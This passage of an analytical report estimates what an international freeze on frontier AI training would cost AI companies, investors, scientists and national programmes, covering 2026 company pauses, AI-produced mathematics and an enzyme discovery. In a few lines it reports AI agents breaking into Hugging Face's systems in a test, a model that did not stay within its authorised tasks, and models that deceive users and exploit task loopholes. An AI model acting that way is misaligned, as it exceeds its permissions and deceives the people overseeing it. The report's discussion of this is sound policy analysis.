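The actual loss was $5.2 billion, so a freeze would have cut it by almost four-fifths. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because they come from press reports of Anthropic's projections, though the revenue figure was within 2% of the audited one.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic stops all its research computing, which an agreement would require only if it restricted research as well as final training runs. If a ban had stopped only final training runs, and these had used a tenth of research compute, Anthropic would have saved about $0.4 billion and still lost $4.8 billion.

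It also assumes that customers would go on paying the same prices. The table below relaxes this, with usage unchanged in every row.

| Anthropic in 2025 | Revenue | Expenses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated by Epoch AI | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| No research compute | $4.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| No research compute, prices 20% lower | $3.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
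| No research compute, prices 40% lower | $2.7 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| No research compute, prices and inference costs both 40% lower | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion |

A 40% price cut would have eliminated the margin between revenue and the cost of inference. If inference costs also fell by 40%, usage would have to grow by two-thirds to bring the loss back to $1.1 billion.

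The same calculation gives a very different result for 2026. If research took 66% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter, a freeze would have saved about $6.6 billion and turned an operating loss of $0.6 billion into a profit of $6 billion, or $24 billion a year. A mature company might be worth 15 to 25 times such a profit, or about $360 billion to $600 billion, compared with the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic when it listed. On these assumptions, 60 to 75% of that value rested on growth that a freeze would put in doubt. The multiple is a judgement, and the true share could be lower, since a company can also grow by finding more customers for its existing models.

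Anthropic could not stop paying for research computing immediately, however. Its amended filing lists about $895 billion of commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, slightly more than the company's run rate. The total is larger than the $518 billion reported in September and seems to include contracts that Anthropic could still cancel. If Anthropic could neither cancel nor sublet anything, and its other expenses stayed at about $30 billion a year, it would be roughly $32 billion short in the first year of a freeze. It could cover that for a while, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a sale of shares to its suppliers brought in about another $105 billion.

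### How quickly rivals catch up

Income from existing models is less secure than it looks because AI models go out of date quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trail the best closed models by only about four months.

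Prices have fallen as rivals have improved. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The investment research firm Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a given amount of text fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Since models also improved, the price of a fixed level of capability probably fell further.

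Cheap rivals have so far gained a larger share of usage than of spending. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customer spending there, so many customers will evidently pay extra for the strongest model. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90% price cut, provided usage keeps growing at its present pace. But part of that growth comes from models becoming capable of new kinds of work, which would happen much less under a freeze.

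Whether rivals would catch up under a freeze depends on the height of the line. A developer that wants to match an existing model must either use as much computing as its maker did or find a more efficient method. If the computing needed for a given capability goes on falling threefold each year, a new entrant that stays under a limit and wants to match Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, would have to wait:

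years to catch up = log(5×10^26 ÷ limit) ÷ log(3)

| Training limit | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of the limit | Years before a new entrant could match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 500 | 5.7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 | 3.6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.5 | 0 |

The waits under the lower limits would probably be longer than these estimates, because the best models of late 2026 are stronger than Grok 4 and efficiency might improve more slowly if nobody could test new methods at large scale. Under the research ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new entrant might never catch up.

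A low line would therefore destroy more of a leading company's expected income but protect more of its present income. A line at 10^27 would do less of both. The leaders could build somewhat larger models than Grok 4, but so could everyone else, and the price of using them would probably fall towards the cost of running them.

### Who would gain and who would lose

A freeze would affect the rest of the industry unevenly, because many companies are at once suppliers, customers, shareholders and rivals of the leading developers.

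| Group | What it would lose | What it would keep or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Most of the growth that their valuations assume | Lower research spending; under a low line, a lasting lead |
| Followers | Under a low line, the chance to draw level | Under a high line, time to draw level |
| Open-weight developers | Under a low line, the ability to publish stronger models | Existing models stay available and may attract customers who want lower prices |
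| Chip makers | Orders for training, and part of the value of their shares in AI companies | Demand for inference |
| Cloud owners | Rent, if tenants fail or a law releases them from contracts; part of the value of their shares in AI companies | Contracted rent, and sites they can let to others |

Followers have less income to lose than the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But followers also have less income to cover their expenses. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million, including $142 million for research compute. Without the research compute, it would still have lost $119 million, more than twice its revenue. Also excluding research compute, Z.ai would have lost $102 million in the first half of that year on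 revenue of $27 million. A freeze under a high line might let such companies match the leaders' models, but they would still have to find customers.

Cloud owners could lose both share value and rental income. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, and both rent it computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to the prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's newer deals with SpaceXAI are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, so a freeze would stop its own plans, but Anthropic would keep paying it rent as long as the contracts held.

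Chip makers have also tied themselves more closely to their customers. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the listing. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia. The International Monetary Fund has warned that share prices, debt repayments and promised revenue could all suffer together if AI earns less than investors expect. The warning was about ordinary commercial disappointment, but a treaty could cause the same linked losses. These would reach well beyond the industry, since AI companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise in the S&P 500 share index in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

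### Would a freeze protect incumbents?

People who distrust the leading developers can object that a freeze would give them a permanent advantage. Today the company with the best model has a few months to profit from it before others catch up. Under a low line nobody could catch up, and a four-month lead at signing might last as long as the agreement. The leaders would also be free of their largest expense. They could raise their prices, or at least stop cutting them, and they would have a private reason to support an agreement that they presented as a safety measure.

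The objection is strongest against a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP combined with a ban on research. It is weak against a limit of 10^27, because newcomers could legally build anything the leaders are known to have built.

Competition among the incumbents would limit their power somewhat, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the frontier and none has held the lead for long. The open-weight models already in circulation would also limit it. The Chinese company Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep offering it. How much more Anthropic could charge than its open rivals would depend on how much customers valued the remaining difference in quality. But that premium would no longer disappear after a few months, so incumbents would still gain something.

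An agreement could address this by regulating price or access. A regulator might cap the price of a frozen model at its running cost plus a fixed margin, or require its owner to serve all customers on the same terms. Prices are normally hard to regulate when products change every few months, but a frozen model would change very little. The regulator would still depend on the company for cost information, and would have to let the company keep some of the savings from cheaper inference to give it a reason to look for them.

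A stronger rule would make the owner license its model to other operators, who would then compete on price. This might work well commercially, but it conflicts with the agreement's purpose because more operators would hold copies of the parameters, and a thief could steal any copy and train it further in secret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats theft of model parameters as one of the main ways its most capable systems could cause harm. Price caps and equal-treatment rules avoid this problem, so they seem the better remedy, even if they would lower prices less.

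A cap would also make the agreement less attractive to the companies it regulates, because some of the protection that critics object to might persuade a leading developer to accept a low line.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

AI companies have never faced a binding international limit, so the closest evidence of what they would accept is the limits they imposed on themselves, or said they would accept, in 2026.

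| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Condition or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do | Would still delay in two specified situations |
| Early June | Anthropic | Said the world should have the option to slow AI development | No pause of its own |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced that it had paused part of its training of new models | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
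| 31 August | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down | One commitment by Anthropic alone; the rest needed others to join |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Had paused training and most other work with its most capable models | Until it was confident of its additional safeguards |
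| 28 September | OpenAI | Had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in tests |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Amodei promised to slow training and releases for as long as safety required | No date or limit |

Anthropic's change in February is the most informative because the company explained its reasoning. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research.

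Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic would delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

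These terms exclude the situation in which the company would lose most by pausing, when a less careful rival is close behind. A working international agreement would remove that situation by stopping the rival too. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and that countries harmonise their rules. So the company's refusal to stop alone does not show that it would refuse to stop along with everyone else. But under the policy's recommendations, a developer could continue if outside bodies judged its case for safety good enough, whereas a fixed limit on training compute would stop it anyway.

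In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a delay rather than a permanent limit. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

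Anthropic took the same position in its listing documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban that work. Yeni Şafak notes that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Anthropic also raised the possibility of nationalisation, which Nolan (2026) discusses among the political risks in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors therefore had some warning that they might lose control of the company's future models, although a takeover by one government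 differs from a limit that applies to everyone.

OpenAI's pauses stopped work that was already under way. Its August pause followed a July test in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the pauses were narrow or short, and OpenAI soon released other models. In October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model in the same series as the one it had shelved, and by the end of November it was selling GPT-6.2.

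### What investors did

Neither company had publicly traded shares until Anthropic listed on 19 November, so for most of the year the only evidence of investors' reactions comes from funding rounds and reported valuations. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion after Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise in February. The company's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which is enough to explain a high valuation. Its suggestion in June that the world might need an option to slow down did it no visible harm, and by mid-August people were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion.

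That figure had fallen to about $1.5 trillion by late October, after Amodei's essay. The timing suggests that investors were not reacting to the essay, since The Tech Portal reports that $2 trillion was still under discussion in early October, several weeks after it appeared. Quarterly revenue growth had meanwhile slowed from about 145% to 47%, and the price cuts had raised doubts about future margins.

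OpenAI's case is also ambiguous. At the end of September, within days of its broadest pause, it was reportedly seeking up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By mid-November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. Both figures were lower than OpenAI had reportedly sought, but the valuation was still almost 50% higher than the $852 billion valuation in March.

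The pause may have cost OpenAI some revenue. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast, which implies a gap of about $12 billion a year. People familiar with the matter blamed the shortfall largely on a weak reception for GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold better, shelving it caused some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much.

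Anthropic's first day of trading gives a slightly cleaner test. In a message that day, Amodei promised to slow training and deployment for as long as safety required, and said that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was still well above the IPO price of $83. The shares later dipped below $83 before rising to 45% above it. Investors plainly did not treat the promise as a threat to most of the company's value. They may have expected any delay to be short, thought that a reputation for safety would attract customers, or not believed him.

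### From a pause to a permanent line

A temporary pause costs a company far less than a permanent limit. Anthropic's research compute in the third quarter of 2026 cost about $0.5 billion a week, by the estimate above, so leaving all of it idle for two weeks would have wasted about $1 billion. A permanent freeze would threaten the $900 billion to $1,140 billion of Anthropic's listing value that depended on growth.

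The delay that Amodei proposed would cost much less than a permanent freeze. If investors discount future income at 10% a year, postponing all that growth by one year would lower its present value by 9%, and postponing it by two years would lower it by 17%. Anthropic would lose about $80 billion to $200 billion, at most about a sixth of what a permanent freeze would put at risk. This estimate assumes that everyone waits and that the income then arrives as planned. If Anthropic paused alone, it could lose more, because competitors could take its customers.

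A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. OpenAI decided when its safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether it still had a significant lead. Under an international limit, governments or an outside body would make that decision, and the company would have to accept it even when its own staff thought the next model was safe. None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether a company would give up that control, so they are weak evidence that any of these companies would accept a permanent external limit. They do show that the leading developers can stop large training runs at short notice without collapsing.

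The pauses also reveal little about how hard a company would fight such a line, which depends partly on who controls the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share, and a trust with a public-benefit mission elects four of its seven directors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the company for giving ordinary shareholders no say in how it is run. They could not vote down a decision to accept a limit, but they could sell their shares, which could make it harder for the company to raise money.

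OpenAI would face that pressure sooner. It ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and was losing about $11 billion a quarter before share-based pay, so its money would last about three years at that rate. A freeze would save it a great deal on research, but OpenAI would also have to persuade investors to keep funding a company that had mainly promised them better models.

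## What scientific research would lose

If an agreement limits frontier AI, a cap on training could stop scientists from building their own models, and a ban on research could make some subjects illegal to study or publish on. Scientists would also lose any discoveries that stronger general models would have produced. These losses come from different parts of the agreement, so an exemption that prevents one may not prevent the others.

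### Models that scientists train themselves

Developers of scientific models often leave out the training compute, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is one unit of training data, such as part of a word or one letter of DNA. The rule fits transformers, the design behind most language models, and is less reliable for other designs.

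Arc Institute's *Evo* (2024), a genome model with seven billion parameters, was trained on over 300 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, which implies about 1.3×10^22 FLOP of training compute. Its successor, Evo 2, has up to 40 billion parameters and a dataset of 8.85 trillion nucleotides, according to NVIDIA, and those figures imply about 2×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B at 6×10^23 FLOP.

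Google DeepMind trained its weather forecasting model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips. The training took less than about 2×10^22 FLOP, which is what those chips would have done at full speed. Apertus, which ETH Zurich and EPFL in Switzerland released in 2025, is one of the largest language models from universities. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^24 FLOP.

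| Model | Field | Training compute | Under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | Genomes | 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Needs approval |
| GraphCast | Weather | At most 2×10^22 FLOP | May need approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6×10^23 FLOP | Needs approval |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2×10^24 FLOP | Banned unless exempt |
| Apertus | General language | 6×10^24 FLOP | Banned |

All five are below 10^25 FLOP, so the middle and high training limits would not have stopped any of them. Smaller projects would fall below even the lowest limit. A materials laboratory that trains a model for less than a week on 16 H100s stays under 10^22 FLOP and needs no permission. Epoch AI also finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most specialised models should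 therefore be well below 10^24 FLOP.

The middle line might not stay harmless for long. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein and genome language models has been growing 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a model would pass 10^25 FLOP about 14 months after Evo 2, and 10^26 after about three years. The estimate is based on only 18 models, and its 90% range is 2-fold to 6-fold a year, so a model could pass 10^25 FLOP anywhere from ten months to over two years after Evo 2.

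### What an exemption would restore

An exemption under the draft by Scher and colleagues could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. Among the models in the table, it could allow Evo 2 and remove much of the uncertainty about approval for the developers of Evo and xTrimoPGLM-100B. It probably would not help Apertus, because Apertus is a general language model.

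It isn't always obvious which models are narrow. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* classes about 13% of the models in its database as general-purpose, and these include the genome model Evo 2 as well as frontier language models. A genome model can't plan or argue, so it seems far from the superintelligence that the draft is meant to prevent. But some biological models predict how easily a virus spreads or resists drugs, and a committee might refuse those out of concern about weapons.

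Even with an exemption for size, developers might not be free to choose their methods. Runs that need approval may use only techniques on the technical body's list, and inspectors would treat newer techniques as evidence of illegal research. Evo 2 uses the StripedHyena 2 architecture, which its developers improved so that the model could take in a million nucleotides at a time. Under the draft, developers of a successor with another new architecture would first have to get the list changed.

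Universities could still train and adapt general language models. With approval, a university could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model of eight billion parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. It could also keep Apertus and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, enough for about 240 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the original data. That is plenty to adapt the model to medicine or law, but not enough to study how large models develop as they learn from scratch.

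The chip rules would affect even scientists who don't train AI, because climate and molecular simulations can run on the same chips. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored site, preferably away from other computer hardware. Inspectors there may slow the connections between chips, which hampers training but still allows inference. Slower connections would also hamper a simulation that spreads one problem across many chips. If the technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. Scher and colleagues would allow different methods at different sites, so a supercomputing centre might get milder terms.

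### Research that scientists could no longer do or publish

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the computing it needs. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites outside inspectors' view, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them.

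The exception for particular applications covers fields such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities.

A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted topics to prohibit and which to control. Scientists could continue controlled research if they let the division review it. The ban on prohibited research would also cover funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, so a professor could break the rules by giving a lecture. The division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies and could propose moving it. The emergency power to change the training limits would also apply to this boundary.

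Each country would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they work now and place auditors in some organisations.

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. These numbers allow a crude estimate of how much published machine-learning work the clause could touch:

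share of published work = people working on restricted topics ÷ people who publish

If conference attendance approximates the number of people who publish, 5,000 researchers on restricted topics would produce about 7% of the work and 35,000 would produce half. The division might therefore have to control or prohibit between 70 and 500 of every thousand machine-learning papers. This assumes that everyone publishes equally and that people with the relevant skills use them on restricted topics. The second assumption is weaker, because many of these people work on applications. Company staff also publish much less than academics, so even the lower figure could be too high. But a cautious division might look at any paper on making training cheaper, which would raise the share.

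The effect on hardware research is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, though most of them publish nothing. They also note that some of the processes for making AI chips are used for smartphone chips too. A ban on better ways of making AI chips could therefore slow progress in ordinary electronics.

### Can anyone separate efficiency research from computer science?

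Computer scientists have long tried to get the same result from fewer operations. A faster way to multiply matrices helps an engineer simulate a bridge, and it also makes AI training cheaper. Better compilers, memory systems and networks have the same double use. Methods that let several hospitals train one diagnostic model without sharing patрatient records do too, because a developer might use similar methods to train a general model across many small sites.

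The transformer shows how hard it would be to judge a paper in advance. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as a method for machine translation, which looks like a permitted application. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A reviewer who wanted to stop it would have had to recognise its wider importance before anyone had built on it.

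Scher and colleagues reply mainly that the restriction is necessary. Without it, training could take so little computing that governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match Grok 4 after about ten years with 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s running for a week. A later post on the blog of MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, suggests that developers who are catching up might improve efficiency as much as 60-fold a year, which would cut the wait to less than three years. A sudden breakthrough or a different approach to AI that needs far less computing could shorten it further.

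Scher and colleagues also want the ban to be narrow, and when they announced the draft they said they hoped it would "only negligibly affect" fields outside AI. They accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a list of approved techniques, intended partly to make the ban's boundary easier to apply, since methods that existed before the agreement would remain available.

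*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" because governments already restrict dangerous research. US law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates free speech. The government also restricted the export of cryptography until 1996. Efficient algorithms are more like cryptography than like bomb designs, which is less encouraging for a ban because cryptography had wide civilian uses and the government eventually gave up much of its control.

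The reply gives a good reason for wanting the ban but doesn't show that anyone could draw a clear boundary. MIRI has since published follow-ups on compute limits, secret projects and verification, but as of September 2026 its blog had no more precise definition of restricted research. The division would have to decide case by case what was restricted, and researchers who were unsure would have to wait for an answer or choose safer topics. Much of the loss to science might therefore be legal research that was delayed or never done.

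Enforcement would also be uneven. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* suggests that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, but offers no evidence for the figure. Scher himself calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Universities would be easy to check because they publish openly, but a secret government laboratory would not be, so the ban could restrict open science more than it restricts the research its supporters fear most.

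### What AI contributed to mathematics in 2026

The value of the discoveries that stronger models would have made is much harder to estimate. The best evidence is what frontier models did in 2026, and the largest set of claimed results is in mathematics.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about one in eleven. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

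OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such a proof is strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a mathematician must still check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and decide whether the claim matters.

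The rest depends on human review, which has barely begun. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts were 2.4% of the release, but a first-day count is weak evidence of how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

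A correct proof may help other mathematicians very little if they cannot understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper away as unintelligible. But Michael Douglas of Harvard said OpenAI's release began "a new era" for mathematics. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

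Credit for an earlier result is also in dispute. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

OpenAI has overstated its results before. In October 2025 one of its managers said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions that the list's keeper had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The 2026 release is much better evidence, since anyone can run the Lean proofs.

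### The enzyme claim

Anthropic's main scientific claim of 2026, announced on 23 September, is that Claude found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 20 for closer study, which would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

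Anthropic's human scientists gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. They do not yet know what the system does, and Anthropic announced the work before other scientists had reviewed it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologist Aaron Engelhart calls the results interesting but preliminary and notes that they do not demonstrate gene editing.

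Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years and made the key finding more than a year earlier, but had not yet published it. The group had regularly used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared important findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, and claims only the pattern beside it as new.

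How much research would lose from a limit on AI depends less on who deserves credit for the finding than on what would have happened without Claude. If Mestre's account is right, his group would have published the finding anyway, and Claude brought it forward by months or perhaps a few years. The search still shows that current models can do weeks of expert work in a day.

### What existing models could still discover

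The 2026 results are mostly examples of what science would keep, because most proposals let owners continue running existing models. Anthropic could still use the Claude model that searched the DNA database, and OpenAI could still use its unreleased mathematics model if training had finished before the agreement began.

Existing models also have much left to do. OpenAI could give its model many thousands more problems, at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Biologists could run similar searches on other enzymes. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that AI's most immediate value is in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, which current models can do. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's claim that the drug maker Novo Nordisk cut the time for a clinical study document from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.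 The figure comes from the product's seller, but even a far smaller saving would continue under a freeze.

Research would lose the discoveries that these models cannot make but their successors would have made. That loss might be large. The best models of 2025 could not have produced the October release, and OpenAI's newer model still failed on most of the problems it received. A stronger model might solve many of these, or design a drug that current models would miss. If the halt ended after ten years, some of those discoveries would be delayed rather than lost, but patients who died in the meantime would not benefit from them.

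Nobody can reliably estimate how much scientific research would lose, because that depends on how capable the next models would be and how fast laboratories and clinical trials could use their ideas. The loss would probably be greater in mathematics than in science as a whole, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while a new medicine needs years of trials however good the model that suggested it.

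Scientists could still lose AI tools they already have, though. Scher and colleagues based their draft on the models of August 2025, which they thought could do little to advance superintelligence simply by running. They say an agreement would also have to control inference if developers had already trained models that could automate AI research. The strongest models of late 2026 may be close enough to that point for negotiators to restrict them.

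### Safety research

Stronger models could help researchers who study how to keep AI under control, both as research tools and as subjects of study, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than today's. Critics of a research ban therefore argue that it would give safety researchers more time but leave them with worse tools. If better models doubled the pace of their work, for example, ten years with the old models would achieve only as much as five with the new ones.

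Scher and colleagues agree that the hardest problems will probably appear in more capable systems, but draw the opposite conclusion, because by then humanity might not be able to recover from a failure. They doubt that the first systems strong enough to do safety research would solve these problems quickly, or that people could trust the answers. They also point out that developers have not solved easier problems in existing models, which still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Safety researchers could work on these easier problems for years without a larger model.

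The research ban could also hinder work on AI safety, because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Training on human ratings began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into useful commercial assistants. The draft might require the division to control or prohibit a similar method today.

One proposed solution is an international facility that would have sole legal access to more powerful models. A safety team that could not continue without a larger training run would apply to the international body. If independent experts agreed that no smaller experiment would do, the body would provide the computing power for that project alone. Researchers would get the model they needed, and no company or government could sell it or use it to get ahead of rivals.

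The facility would be dangerous to run because it would hold the most capable models in the world. A thief or a careless employee could do more harm there than anywhere else, and its experiments might reveal how to build stronger systems. It would also suit some kinds of safety research better than others. A team testing whether a control method still works on a slightly stronger model could ask for a single run, but a team that wanted AI to do most of the research would need a series of increasingly capable models, which is close to what the halt is meant to prevent.

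The draft already allows a small version of the facility, because its exemptions can cover safety evaluations above 10^24 FLOP. But one possible condition for ending the halt is that the safety field has years of proven success. If that success requires experiments on stronger models, the facility would have to open well before the halt could end.

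## Which national AI programmes each line would stop

Many governments now support a sovereign AI programme, an effort to build AI models or computing capacity under national control. A training limit near 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the largest model in most of these programmes. A limit of 10^26 or 10^27 would have stopped no publicly known model outside the United States, though it would rule out larger models that some governments hope to train later.

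### Estimating the size of a national model

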